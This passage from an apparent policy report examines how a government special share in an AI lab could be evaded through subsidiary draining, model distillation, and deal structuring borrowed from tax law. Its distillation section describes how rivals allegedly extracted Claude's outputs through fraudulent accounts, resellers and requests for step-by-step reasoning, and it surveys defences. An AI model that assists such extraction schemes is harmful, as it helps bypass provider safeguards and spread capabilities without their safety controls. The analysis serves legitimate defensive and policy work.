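A parent can also leave a protected subsidiary with little worth protecting without changing who owns it. Nexperia alleges something similar in its lawsuit, claiming that Wingtech and the other defendants set up a competing supply chain in China and disrupted its business (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). No court has ruled on this claim. But Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese arm has been approving domestic wafer suppliers and producing chips on larger wafers, so part of Nexperia's business can already run without its Dutch headquarters.

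Draining would be much easier at DeepMind, because the company DeepMind is different from the lab called Google DeepMind. The lab is a research division that Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and many of its researchers work in California. In its accounts for 2024, DeepMind says that it relies on other group companies for staff who are "an integral part" of its research and development services, and that its purpose is to develop AI capabilities for the group.

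Under contracts for research services, the customer usually owns the results. The weights of Gemini, Google's main model, may therefore never have belonged to the company in which Britain would hold its share. Even if they did, Google could drain the company in a few ordinary steps:

1. It offers 300 London researchers contracts with another Google company, perhaps at the same desks.
2. It assigns the next model to a team in California.
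3. It buys fewer research services from DeepMind, whose income falls.
4. It sells the California team or licenses the model, and the special share in DeepMind gives Britain no say.

The staff rule drafted earlier would cover the first step if "another organisation" included sister companies, so the articles should expressly include them. In the second and third steps, Google would give new work to someone else without transferring anything, so no rule about sales, licences or departures would apply.

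US Steel's charter restricts this kind of neglect by requiring government consent before the company reduces its scheduled investment or closes its plants, so Nippon Steel can't freely run it down and serve American customers from mills in Japan. A lab's parent could similarly promise that the lab would keep a minimum number of core staff and a minimum share of the group's computing power for training.

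Such minimums would be much harder to set for a lab than for a steel mill. Steel plants last for decades, while a research group may grow or shrink by half within a year because its ideas have worked or failed. A minimum that seemed modest in 2026 could force Google to keep a team in London working on methods that everyone else had abandoned. A better rule would require notice if core staff or computing power fell by more than a fifth within 12 months, and consent before protected work moved to a group company that hadn't accepted the same rules. Even then, a special share in the London company could not stop Alphabet from starting its next model in California.

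## What if a rival copies the model from its outputs?

A rival can also learn from a lab's model by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and labs routinely do it with their own models. Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The dispute is about developers that distil a competitor's model without permission.

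### How the student learns

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. A developer that can see all the teacher's probabilities can train the student to reproduce them. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

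loss = Σ p(w) × ln( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and Σ sums over all possible tokens. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the modern form of the method in 2015. They flattened both sets of probabilities during training so that unlikely tokens counted for more.

For example, after the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. The loss is about 0.23. From this one example the student learns the right answer and how unlikely each wrong answer should be.

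A developer distilling a model through a lab's commercial service normally gets only text, as *DistillGuard* (2026) notes. The developer sees "Canberra" but not the probabilities of the alternatives, so the loss is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. Averaged over many answers, this text-only loss equals the first loss plus a constant that the student cannot change. Training on text therefore moves the student towards the same target, but it takes more answers because each one shows only one of the teacher's choices.

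### What the copier gains and still lacks

A model that is already good can improve a lot by training on a few of another model's answers. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues took a free Alibaba model and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when it was made to reason for longer. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose only from 49% to 60%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73%. Mathematics depends heavily on method and the science questions more on knowledge, so the training probably mainly improved how the model used knowledge it already had.

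Most of that knowledge came from Alibaba's model, which took far more chips and data to train. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot be used to steal an entire model. A rival still needs a base model, the computing power to train it, and the rest of the training data.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects measures against distillation to slow the updates that Chinese labs make to existing models, and limits on computing power to have a major effect on the large training runs behind each new generation.

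### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' China committee in a memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used disguised third-party routes to get around access restrictions (The News International). OpenAI also said that the employees had written code to collect its models' answers for distillation. The same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google had tracked more than 100,000 prompts intended to replicate Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and its systems had countered them automatically (ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*).

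Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, has made the most detailed accusations. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven developers and gave much larger figures.

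| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
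| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

The developers used different methods. DeepSeek had Claude write out reasoning step by step and grade answers, and a student model can train on those grades. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the replies as its own model's, and saved some of them for training. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

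Only Anthropic has the full logs, so outsiders can't easily check these counts. Its early counts may also be too low. In June it told the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee that it had linked 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba since April, Tom's Hardware reported. Three months later it gave a figure for May to July that was five times as high.

American security agencies back the accusations and go further. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Toner had told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up.

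Toner's view seems better supported. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of that total. Errors also weaken the agencies' advisory. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they came out in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

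Still, *s1* showed that a small amount of well-chosen data can matter. In November, people familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that its next flagship model was late, and one of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture. DeepSeek and Z.AI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Chinese government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

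Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's complaint in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. The complaint is awkward because Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites, but the accounts it complained about were still false.

### What Washington has done

As of December 2026, the federal government has responded mostly with warnings, advice and proposals. In an April memo described by ASIS International, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China and other foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation. The September advisory recommended that labs detect suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers and share intelligence with one another.

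Congress has passed no law on copying models from their outputs. H.R. 8283, a House bill meant to deter the theft of American models, was still pending in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In late October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026).

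In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged a ban on Chinese AI models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). A ban would reduce the copiers' sales but not stop the copying.

Trump administration officials have also threatened sanctions, according to Semafor, but they do not appear to have imposed any for distillation itself. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba in a case about chip diversion (The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*).

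The department's rule on overseas data centres, in force since 19 November, may hurt copiers more than any of this. It requires licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power from abroad. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely. No rule requires American labs to make their models harder to copy.

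### How well a lab can protect itself

A lab can make its model harder to copy by showing less of its output. Claude, for example, now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which is less useful for training a rival model. Labs can also put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into their models' text. This may help them recognise a model trained on that text later, but it doesn't prevent the copying.

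Researchers have also tried to make a model's answers less useful for training a copy. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested a method in which a model first reasons properly and then rewrites the reasoning to make it less instructive. Two small models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, performed worse after training on the rewritten text. Their performance barely dropped when the model being copied instead tried to write unhelpful reasoning from the start.

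*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tests changing the style of a model's answers when a query looks malicious. It reports that the answers stay largely correct and that models from several families learn less when trained on them. The method depends on recognising malicious queries, which is hard when a rival buys ordinary customers' conversations.

Blocking questions on dangerous subjects may not be enough. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teacher models on questions from standard tests, then trained student models on the teachers' unrelated output. Every student improved on GPQA, the set of science questions used for *s1*, even those trained only on sequences of numbers. Hidden instructions to refuse certain requests passed to students only weakly through text, but more strongly through full probabilities.

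*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a teacher model passed traits to a student through number sequences only when both had started from the same model or a very similar one. A foreign rival usually starts from its own model, so this result may not apply to it. But Anthropic reports from its own research that training a student on a teacher's ordinary conversations can move the student closer to dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, while the teacher's safeguards don't transfer.

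Anyone who claims that a defence works should state what attack it worked against. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes stating how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts it has and what the service returns. A defence that works against 10,000 queries may fail against the millions described in Anthropic's reports.

### Why a consent trigger misses it

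The proposed test for licences is whether another party could train a comparable model after the lab stopped dealing with it. A rival that copied the model from its outputs might meet that test, because it keeps the answers after the lab closes its accounts. But it would not need the government's consent, because the test has an exception for customers who receive only outputs. Without that exception, every customer would need consent, since anyone can save answers and train on them.

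A narrower exception wouldn't solve the problem, because a lab has to know whom it is dealing with before it can ask for consent. The copiers in Anthropic's reports used false names and went through resellers. SenseTime bought conversations second-hand, so it didn't need to deal with Anthropic to get them. The lab hasn't agreed to the copying, and its terms of service forbid it, so a minister has no decision by the lab to veto. Definitions of control don't help either, because the copier gains no votes, board seats or contractual power over the lab.

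The articles can still cover copying that the lab allows. A lab should need consent to let an outsider train a competing model on its outputs, to supply full probabilities or unsummarised reasoning, or to release a known copier from legal claims. Many customers legitimately use a large model's answers to train a small one for a narrow task, such as sorting invoices, so the articles could exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. That amount should include the power used to train the base model. Otherwise *s1* would be exempt, because its own training took only 26 minutes.

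### Duties in place of a veto

To deal with copying that the lab hasn't agreed to, the articles could require the lab to meet a security standard, check its customers and report incidents. A veto can't enforce these duties, because it can only stop the lab from doing something. If the lab neglected its customer checks, the special shareholder would have to ask a court to enforce the duty.

US Steel's charter suggests a way around this, since the veto it grants over investment cuts works much like a duty to invest. A lab could adopt a written protection plan and need the special shareholder's consent to weaken it or to offer a new model outside it. The special shareholder would then have a veto over how the lab runs its service, but not over who gets its technology.

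A usage limit on each customer account would have caught little, because Anthropic's February figures work out at fewer than 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, and many honest customers exceed that. The plan should require the lab to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, and to verify who is behind any group of accounts that together sends a large volume of requests. Cloud companies and resellers that sell access to the model should have to do the same.

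A reasonable rule would require labs to report an incident within perhaps ten days of first suspecting a large campaign, and to correct the figures later. The Alibaba count shows why first estimates may need correcting.

The special shareholder should be slower to require labs to alter their answers to suspected copiers. A lab that wrongly suspected a hospital might give it subtly worse advice without telling it, so blocking the account would be safer. Toner warned that measures against distillation can flag legitimate users and make American companies less competitive. Identity checks also reduce customers' privacy somewhat.

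A veto over the plan could also become a veto over product launches, which would give a minister more opportunities to demand favours. The articles could let the minister refuse only if an independent assessor found that the plan did not meet the agreed standard, and could treat two weeks without a reply as consent.

Even a strict plan would bind only one lab. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of its Fable model, gave up when the safeguards held, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. To stop this, a government would need the same rules at every leading lab, which it could impose far more easily by statute than by negotiating a special share in each.

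## Can tax law's anti-avoidance rules close the gaps?

The clauses drafted so far each cover a known route, and a buyer with good lawyers will look for one that none of them covers. Tax authorities have long dealt with this problem. A company may save a lot of tax by structuring a deal to fall just outside a definition, so its advisers look for gaps, and legislators amend the definitions when advisers find them. Tax law now has mechanical rules, which count shares by formula, and general rules, which depend on an arrangement's purpose. A lab's articles could use both kinds of rule.

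### Counting connected people's shares

An investor can stay below an ownership limit by putting shares in the name of a relative or a company. Attribution rules treat one person as owning another's shares whether or not the two cooperate, so nobody has to prove that they had an understanding, as concert-party rules often require. Section 382 of the US tax code (govinfo, *Internal Revenue Code § 382*) treats a person and their spouse, children, grandchildren and parents as one individual. It also treats shares held by a company as owned by the company's shareholders, in proportion to their stakes. In one example in the Internal Revenue Service's *Definition of ownership change under section 382* (2013), an investor owns 60% of a company that owns 70% of a joint venture, which owns 20% of the taxpayer. The investor counts as owning 60% × 70% × 20%, or 8.4%, of the taxpayer.

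Multiplying ownership percentages along a chain of companies correctly measures who owns a company's value, but it understates control, so the test for parent companies is applied to each link separately.

British tax law can attribute other people's rights to a person, as well as their shares. Under section 451 of the Corporation Tax Act 2010, the rights of a person's nominees, controlled companies and associates, including siblings and business partners, can count as that person's own. If a lab copied this rule, an investor with 8% of the votes whose brother could nominate a director would count as having both the votes and the right to nominate.

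A formula does not depend on how people behave. In 2001 the House of Lords confirmed that the British rule applied automatically, so a small company could lose a lower tax rate because of a business it had no real dealings with. Parliament softened the rule in 2011, and associates' rights now count when deciding who gets the lower rate only if the companies depend on each other commercially. A lab could apply the automatic rule to nominees and controlled companies, and let relatives and business partners show that they act separately.

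### Section 382 and a lab's funding rounds

Section 382 also defines a gradual change of ownership. Congress wrote it to stop profitable companies from buying loss-making ones mainly to deduct their losses. After an "ownership change", a company can use its old losses each year only up to its value multiplied by an official interest rate.

An ownership change happens when holders of 5% or more have together increased their stakes by more than 50 percentage points within three years. The test compares each holder's current stake with its lowest stake in that period and adds up only the increases.

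A loss-making American lab already has to apply section 382's test and keep records of its 5% holders. Some American companies have also written the section's definitions into their charters, which void share purchases that would create a new 5% holder, so the definitions can work outside a tax statute.

Suppose a lab's founders own all 1 billion of its shares, and three unconnected investors, A, B and C, each buy new shares in a separate round.

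| Date | Event | Total shares | Combined stake of A, B and C | Ownership change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A buys 250 million | 1.25 billion | 20% | No |
| March 2025 | B buys 250 million | 1.5 billion | 33.3% | No |
| March 2026 | C buys 500 million | 2 billion | 50% | No, because the rise must exceed 50 points |
| December 2026 | The lab buys back 100 million from the founders | 1.9 billion | 52.6% | Yes |

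The last event causes an ownership change although no investor bought anything. The founders still hold 47.4%, far more than anyone else, and no new person controls the lab. If the lab had waited until April 2027, A's purchase would have fallen outside the three-year period, the increases would have totaled about 40 points, and there would have been no ownership change.

The test flags ordinary fundraising, and it can also miss a real takeover. Suppose a foreign state buys 49% of a lab, waits a little over three years and buys another 49%. Its stake has risen only 49 points from its lowest level in the second period, which is too little to count as a change, although the state now owns 98%. In a similar example from the Internal Revenue Service, one buyer takes 40% of a company and another takes 20% three and a half years later. The first purchase doesn't count, even though the buyers are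 business partners and the first knew of the second's plans.

Another problem is that the rules generally treat small investors who buy newly issued shares as a single new 5% holder, so a large stock-market listing can cause an ownership change by itself. *Final Regs Modify Stock Ownership Segregation Rules* (Tax Notes, 1993) reports that the Treasury made exceptions that year for certain share issues. A lab's articles should not group unrelated investors in this way at all.

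Two features of Section 382 are still worth borrowing. It measures stakes by value, so it would count ordinary non-voting shares, and it adds up increases whether or not they are related. A lab could use both but measure increases from the ownership that the special shareholder last approved, instead of over a three-year window. If foreign holders of 5% or more had together gained 25 percentage points since then, the lab would have to report it. Requiring only a report would avoid the forced sales that made the old caps at BAE and Rolls-Royce unpopular, and the 15% limit would still apply to each foreign holder.

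### Options that already work like shares

An investor can hold a right to buy shares instead of the shares themselves. Section 382 says that, unless regulations provide otherwise, an option counts as exercised if exercising it would cause an ownership change. Companies found this hard to apply. In its *Final Regulations Under Section 382 of the Internal Revenue Code of 1986* (1994), the IRS replaced the automatic rule with a narrower one. An option now counts only if a principal purpose behind it is to avoid an ownership change or soften its effects, and only if it does one of the following:

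- gives its holder much of what a shareholder has;
- would take the holder and related persons above 50%, along with their other interests;
- helps the company to create income before the holder exercises it.

For the first of these tests, the IRS compares the option's price with the value of the shares and considers whether the holder can take part in management. Its exemptions include ordinary employee options, options that secure a typical loan, and genuine rights of first refusal between shareholders. The New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report 751* had supported the proposed version as a "major simplification" because companies could mostly ignore options unless something objective suggested avoidance.

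Suppose a foreign fund owns 14% of a lab and pays the founders $6 billion for options on another 20%. It can exercise them at one cent a share, and it already attends the lab's strategy meetings. The fund has paid almost the full price and will lose its money if the lab fails, so the articles should treat it as owning 34%. An option to buy at today's market price, with no say in the business, is closer to a bet on the lab's growth. The IRS does not treat a share in future growth as enough by itself to establish ownership.

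The lab should leave out the purpose requirement for options like the fund's, because the fund has an owner's stake whatever its purpose. It could keep the exemption for loans if a foreign lender needed consent before taking the shares after a default.

### Deals in steps

American courts use the step-transaction doctrine to treat formally separate steps as one deal. A deal split into two rounds of hiring shows how their three tests differ. The staff rule drafted earlier requires consent if a lab agrees that another organisation will hire ten or more of its core staff within 12 months. Suppose a rival hires nine of the lab's core staff in January 2027 and nine more in February 2028.

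- **Binding commitment:** the two hirings count as one if, in January 2027, the lab was already bound to let the second group go.
- **End result:** they count as one if the parties intended from the start that eighteen people would move.
- **Mutual interdependence:** they count as one if the first hiring would have made little sense without the second.

A careful lab would avoid the binding-commitment test by signing nothing about the second group. An email setting out the whole plan would be enough to meet the end-result test, so that test is the best of the three for a lab's articles.

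US banks must generally report cash transactions above $10,000, and the rule in eCFR's *Structured transactions* forbids anyone to structure transactions, for example by splitting them, to evade those reports. A lab's articles could similarly forbid splitting up hiring, chip sales or share purchases to avoid the veto.

Treating several steps as one transaction helps only if the list covers the combined result. If a court joined the steps of the two-step venture described earlier, the result would still be a company that the lab controls, and Rolls-Royce's wording permits transfers to such a company. The court could find a breach only if it also treated the partner's 49% stake as a transfer to the partner.

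### Taxing the move of a whole team

Germany taxes companies that move an entire activity abroad to a related company, even if they sell no single valuable asset. The German rules call such an activity a function, and define it as a business activity made up of similar tasks that particular departments carry out. The introduction to the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Funktionsverlagerungsverordnung* (2022), a draft of the detailed rules, explains that a 2021 law gave these transfers their own paragraph. The tax authority can value the staff's work, the assets and the business opportunities as one package.

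KPMG points out that the old text referred to a function moving with its opportunities and risks, the transferred assets *and* other benefits, while the present text refers to assets *or* other benefits. A research team could therefore count as a function even if its patents stayed behind. For a lab, "the activity of training frontier models" would be useful to protect, because Google could reduce DeepMind's London work without selling any asset.

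Two German exceptions make sense for tax but would be dangerous in a lab's articles. According to Haufe, the package rule does not apply if the recipient works only for the company that moved the function and receives its costs plus a margin, because the profits then stay with the original company. But a foreign subsidiary with 300 researchers who work only for the lab still has people who know how to train the model. The original 2008 rules also excluded duplication, yet a copy that leaves the original intact is the main danger for a lab. Under those rules, a company that helped a foreign affiliate take up an activity had not transferred it unless the company cut back its own activity within five years.

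American law has a similar rule for transfers of intangible property to a foreign subsidiary in return for shares. Section 367(d) of the tax code makes the parent report income as if it had sold the property for payments that depended on its later use. Since 2017 the definition of intangible property has included "workforce in place", meaning a team already assembled, together with the team's terms of employment.

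Amazon's dispute with the IRS shows why naming the team matters. In 2005 Amazon began sharing technology for its European business with a subsidiary in Luxembourg, which paid it about $255 million for existing assets. The IRS argued that the payment should have been roughly $3.5 billion, including the value of assets such as Amazon's workforce and culture of innovation. In 2019 a federal appeals court sided with Amazon because the older regulations did not cover these assets, but said the IRS would have won under the 2017 definition. If a lab's articles protected only "intellectual property", it could make the same argument after moving its researchers and weights to its own subsidiary abroad.

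Tax authorities can also correct a price years later if a technology earns far more than expected, but a minister who approves a transfer because a model looks harmless cannot make a similar correction once the weights have been transferred.

### Rules against avoidance in general

Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, covers arrangements for which a tax advantage was a main purpose. It counteracts them only if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the *double reasonableness* test. A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still ask whether a reasonable person could disagree, and if so the scheme stands. The tax authority, HMRC, has the burden of proof and must get an independent panel's opinion before applying the rule.

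Under the American economic substance rule, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than tax. The rule catches circular deals in which money leaves a company and returns to it. A lab's deal with a foreign buyer would usually pass, because the buyer really pays and the lab needs the money.

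The foreign-investment regulations have their own anti-avoidance clause, section 800.213 (reproduced by FindLaw), which lets CFIUS review any arrangement whose structure is "designed or intended to evade or circumvent" its powers. In one example, a foreign company gives money to an American citizen, who informally agrees to buy an American business on its behalf. In another, the citizen gets a minority stake with a say over sensitive personal data. An older version, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* in the Code of Federal Regulations, required officials to disregard the device and apply the law to the substance of the transaction. The underlying deal still had to fall within the law under that version, but the present text makes the evasive arrangement itself reviewable.

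| Deal | British double reasonableness | American economic substance | CFIUS wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen buys 20% of a lab with a foreign fund's money and on its behalf | Probably caught | Probably caught | Caught |
| A lab puts its weights into a joint venture that it controls, mainly to avoid asking for consent | Arguable, since the articles permit each step | Probably not caught, because the venture does real business | Caught if somebody proves the intention |
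| A lab licenses its weights because it needs money, with no thought of the veto | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

The CFIUS wording handles the joint venture best, although "evade" is ambiguous. A company that chooses a type of deal the law doesn't cover might argue that this isn't evasion. AMD could have made that argument about its Chinese venture, which fell outside CFIUS's powers at the time.

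Some sanctions rules avoid the argument by covering results as well as intentions. The Ukraine-related rule in CustomsMobile's *Evasions; attempts; causing violations; conspiracies* prohibits any transaction that "evades or avoids" a sanction or has the purpose of doing so. That wording would be too broad for a veto over labs, because any lawful alternative to a listed act avoids the list in some sense.

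The last deal in the table matters most. Microsoft and OpenAI presumably had no veto in mind when they agreed their licence in 2019, so a rule about purpose would not have covered it. Only a list of acts defined by their effect, such as enabling the other party to continue alone, would have required consent.

### Acting before the deal

A tax authority can usually deal with avoidance after the fact. HMRC normally has four years to correct a company's tax, or 20 if the company deliberately got it wrong, and it can charge interest. But a special shareholder's veto works only if the lab recognises, before it signs, that a deal needs consent. A purpose test would leave that judgement to the people trying to avoid the veto.

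The articles could require the directors to tell the special shareholder in writing, for each large deal, whether they had considered a version that needed consent and why they had rejected it. A false statement would be much easier to prove than a bad purpose. In 1994 the Internal Revenue Service dropped a similar disclosure duty for options because the benefits did not justify the burden on companies. The burden here would be lighter, because one lab's large deals are far fewer than the options American companies issue.

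### How courts read a company's articles

British courts have interpreted tax statutes in light of their purpose since *Ramsay v IRC* (1981), when the House of Lords considered a circular scheme as a whole. But they treat a company's articles as a contract that outsiders may also rely on, so they are reluctant to interpret the articles using background that a reader of the public register could not know. A minister might therefore be unable to rely on what the parties said in negotiations.

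English judges can still fill a gap when the document as a whole requires it. In *Attorney General of Belize v Belize Telecom* (2009), the holder of a special share in a telephone company could appoint and remove certain directors if it also held at least 37.5% of the company's shares. When its holding fell below that level, the company's articles left nobody able to remove the directors it had appointed. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Belize, decided that the articles must mean those directors lost their seats. A court might be less willing to add a new kind of transaction to a list of those a government can veto.

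Delaware's courts interpret special rights strictly, so a few words can decide a case. In 1989, during the Time–Warner merger, a judge held that Warner's preferred shareholders had no separate vote on a merger that would replace their shares, because their voting right covered changes to the charter, not mergers. In *Elliott Associates v Avatex* (1998), preferred shareholders did get a vote, because their charter covered changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A lab's charter should therefore state the purpose of its general anti-avoidance clause and say expressly that courts may treat connected steps as one transaction.

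### A purpose test joined to examples

The strongest objection to a general clause is that it deters honest deals. The British rule is narrow partly because the lawyer Graham Aaronson, whose 2011 report led to it, warned that a broad rule would make sensible tax planning uncertain. An investor in a lab would have more to lose than a tax saving, because a minister's refusal could end the whole deal.

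Investors can use a precise list to check whether a rule covers them, but they can also use it to plan around the rule. In the American rules against cooperating with foreign boycotts, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Evasion* combines a general ban on evasion with examples that are "illustrative, not comprehensive". In the first example, an insurer refuses to tell a boycotting country where it does business, then prints the information in its annual report for the first time and mails the report to that country's officials. This counts as evasion unless the insurer had an unrelated business reason.

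A lab's articles could do the same. In plain words, the clause might read as follows.

*An arrangement needs the special shareholder's prior written consent if it would give anyone substantially what a listed act would have given them, and one of its main purposes is to avoid the need for consent. Examples are:*

- *a purchase by someone who acts for another person or uses another person's money;*
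- *a sale, hiring or transfer split into parts, or spread over time, to stay below a threshold;*
- *the use of a new company, or a change in an existing one, to receive something that the buyer could not have received directly.*

*The examples do not limit the rule. It does not apply to ordinary employee share options, ordinary rights of first refusal, or anything that the special shareholder has cleared in advance.*

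If a deal matched one of the examples, the lab would have to show an unrelated business reason for its structure. In any other case, the special shareholder would have to prove an avoidance purpose before an independent panel like the one that advises on British tax cases. The buyer alone may have that purpose, as in the CFIUS examples, so a lab that made reasonable enquiries and found nothing should not be in breach.

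Advance clearance would remove much of the remaining uncertainty. HMRC offers no clearance under Britain's general anti-abuse rule, and the IRS has said it will not rule in advance on whether the economic substance rule applies. Both agencies do rule in advance on narrower points. For example, a British company planning a share exchange can ask HMRC to confirm that it accepts the company's commercial reasons for it, and HMRC has 30 days to answer or ask for more information. The clearance is void if the company left out an important fact.

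HMRC would struggle to offer advance clearance for every tax scheme, but a special shareholder would deal with only one lab. It could answer within 30 days, and if it did not, the general clause could be treated as not applying, except where weights or unpublished methods would leave the lab. It should publish its reasons without the commercial details, so that later investors could use each answer as an example.

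## How would a breach be found and undone, and what does a broad definition cost?

Even a definition with no gaps has no effect until somebody decides that a deal falls within it. Existing special shares mostly leave that decision to the company, which usually wants the deal.

### Who decides that a deal needs consent

At Rolls-Royce, the directors decide which shareholders are foreign. When an investor reports a stake of 3% or more, the directors may ask for its nationality and for evidence, and may overrule its answer. They may assume that any other share is not foreign-held unless a director has reason to think otherwise. They need not give reasons, and under the company's articles nobody can challenge their decisions "on any ground whatsoever". That wording binds the minister as well as the investor, so a board that wrongly classed a friendly fund as not foreign could cite it if the minister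 objected.

A court would probably still intervene if directors misused the power. An oil company's articles let its directors suspend investors' votes when the investors withheld information, but in *Eclairs v JKX* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the directors could not do so to win a shareholder vote. That protects investors from a hostile board, but a minister complaining about a careless board would have a weaker case, because Rolls-Royce's articles also free directors from liability if they act reasonably and in good faith.

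BAE asks for more information. Its directors generally may not register a new shareholder without a declaration of whether the shares will be foreign-held. They can demand a fresh declaration at any time, and if they suspect that a share is foreign-held, they must record it as such unless the holder satisfies them otherwise. A lab with a few dozen investors could adopt the same rules at little expense.

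At Rolls-Royce, the minister can ask the company's auditors to settle the value of an asset sale. The auditors are more independent than the directors, though the company pays them. But their decision is conclusive, so a minister who asks for a figure has to accept it. Disputes at a lab would also mostly be about what a recipient could do with a model, which accountants are not qualified to judge. A technical assessor chosen jointly by the lab and the government would be a better judge of that.

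The weakest point is a deadline in Article 18(b). If Rolls-Royce wants to change its general definitions, it must notify the minister, who has 20 business days to say whether the change would harm the special share's rights. If the minister says nothing, the company may go ahead.

One of those definitions is "Group", and Rolls-Royce can transfer assets to any member of the group without consent. Suppose a lab with the same articles won the three quarters of votes cast that it needed to redefine "Group" to include any company in which it held 20%. If officials then missed the letter for four weeks, the lab could transfer its weights without consent to a company 80% owned by outsiders.

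The minister could reply that Article 18 separately requires consent for anything that alters the article's effect, but the company would answer that the specific rule on definitions overrides the general one. BAE avoids the problem by listing the important definitions among the provisions it cannot change without written consent. A lab should do the same for every definition used in its consent triggers.

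### What a forced sale can fix

BAE and Rolls-Royce enforce their limits on foreign holders with the 21-day notice, loss of votes and forced sale described earlier, and the directors may extend the notice period. After a forced sale, the former holder gets the proceeds, and the buyer gets good title even if the directors made a mistake in the procedure.

This works well for a listed company, because the shares still exist and somebody else will buy them. It would work less well for an unlisted lab, because few acceptable buyers could raise within three weeks the nearly $26 billion that 3% of OpenAI would cost. Loss of votes would be more useful there.

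None of these remedies does much about a copied model.

| Remedy | Excess shares | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| 21-day notice | The holder has time to find a buyer | The recipient has time to make more copies |
| Forced sale | The shares go to an acceptable owner | There is nothing to sell, because the lab still has the original |
| Loss of votes | The holder's formal influence stops at once | The recipient doesn't need votes to run the model |
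| Court order to delete | Not needed | Works only if a court can reach the recipient and the recipient obeys |

Damages would not help much either. A minister with a £1 share loses almost no money when a lab transfers a model, so a court might award almost nothing. The lab could agree in advance to pay a fixed sum for a breach. English courts have enforced such sums since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015) unless they are out of all proportion to the interest they protect. A large sum might deter a lab, but the recipient would still keep the model.

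Making the transfer itself reversible for a while is more useful. A lab could deliver weights only encrypted and release the key after the special shareholder had consented in writing. If the lab had misread the articles, the recipient would hold a file it couldn't use. This adds little burden, but it doesn't help with methods that an engineer explains in a meeting.

### Does a deal without consent bind the other side?

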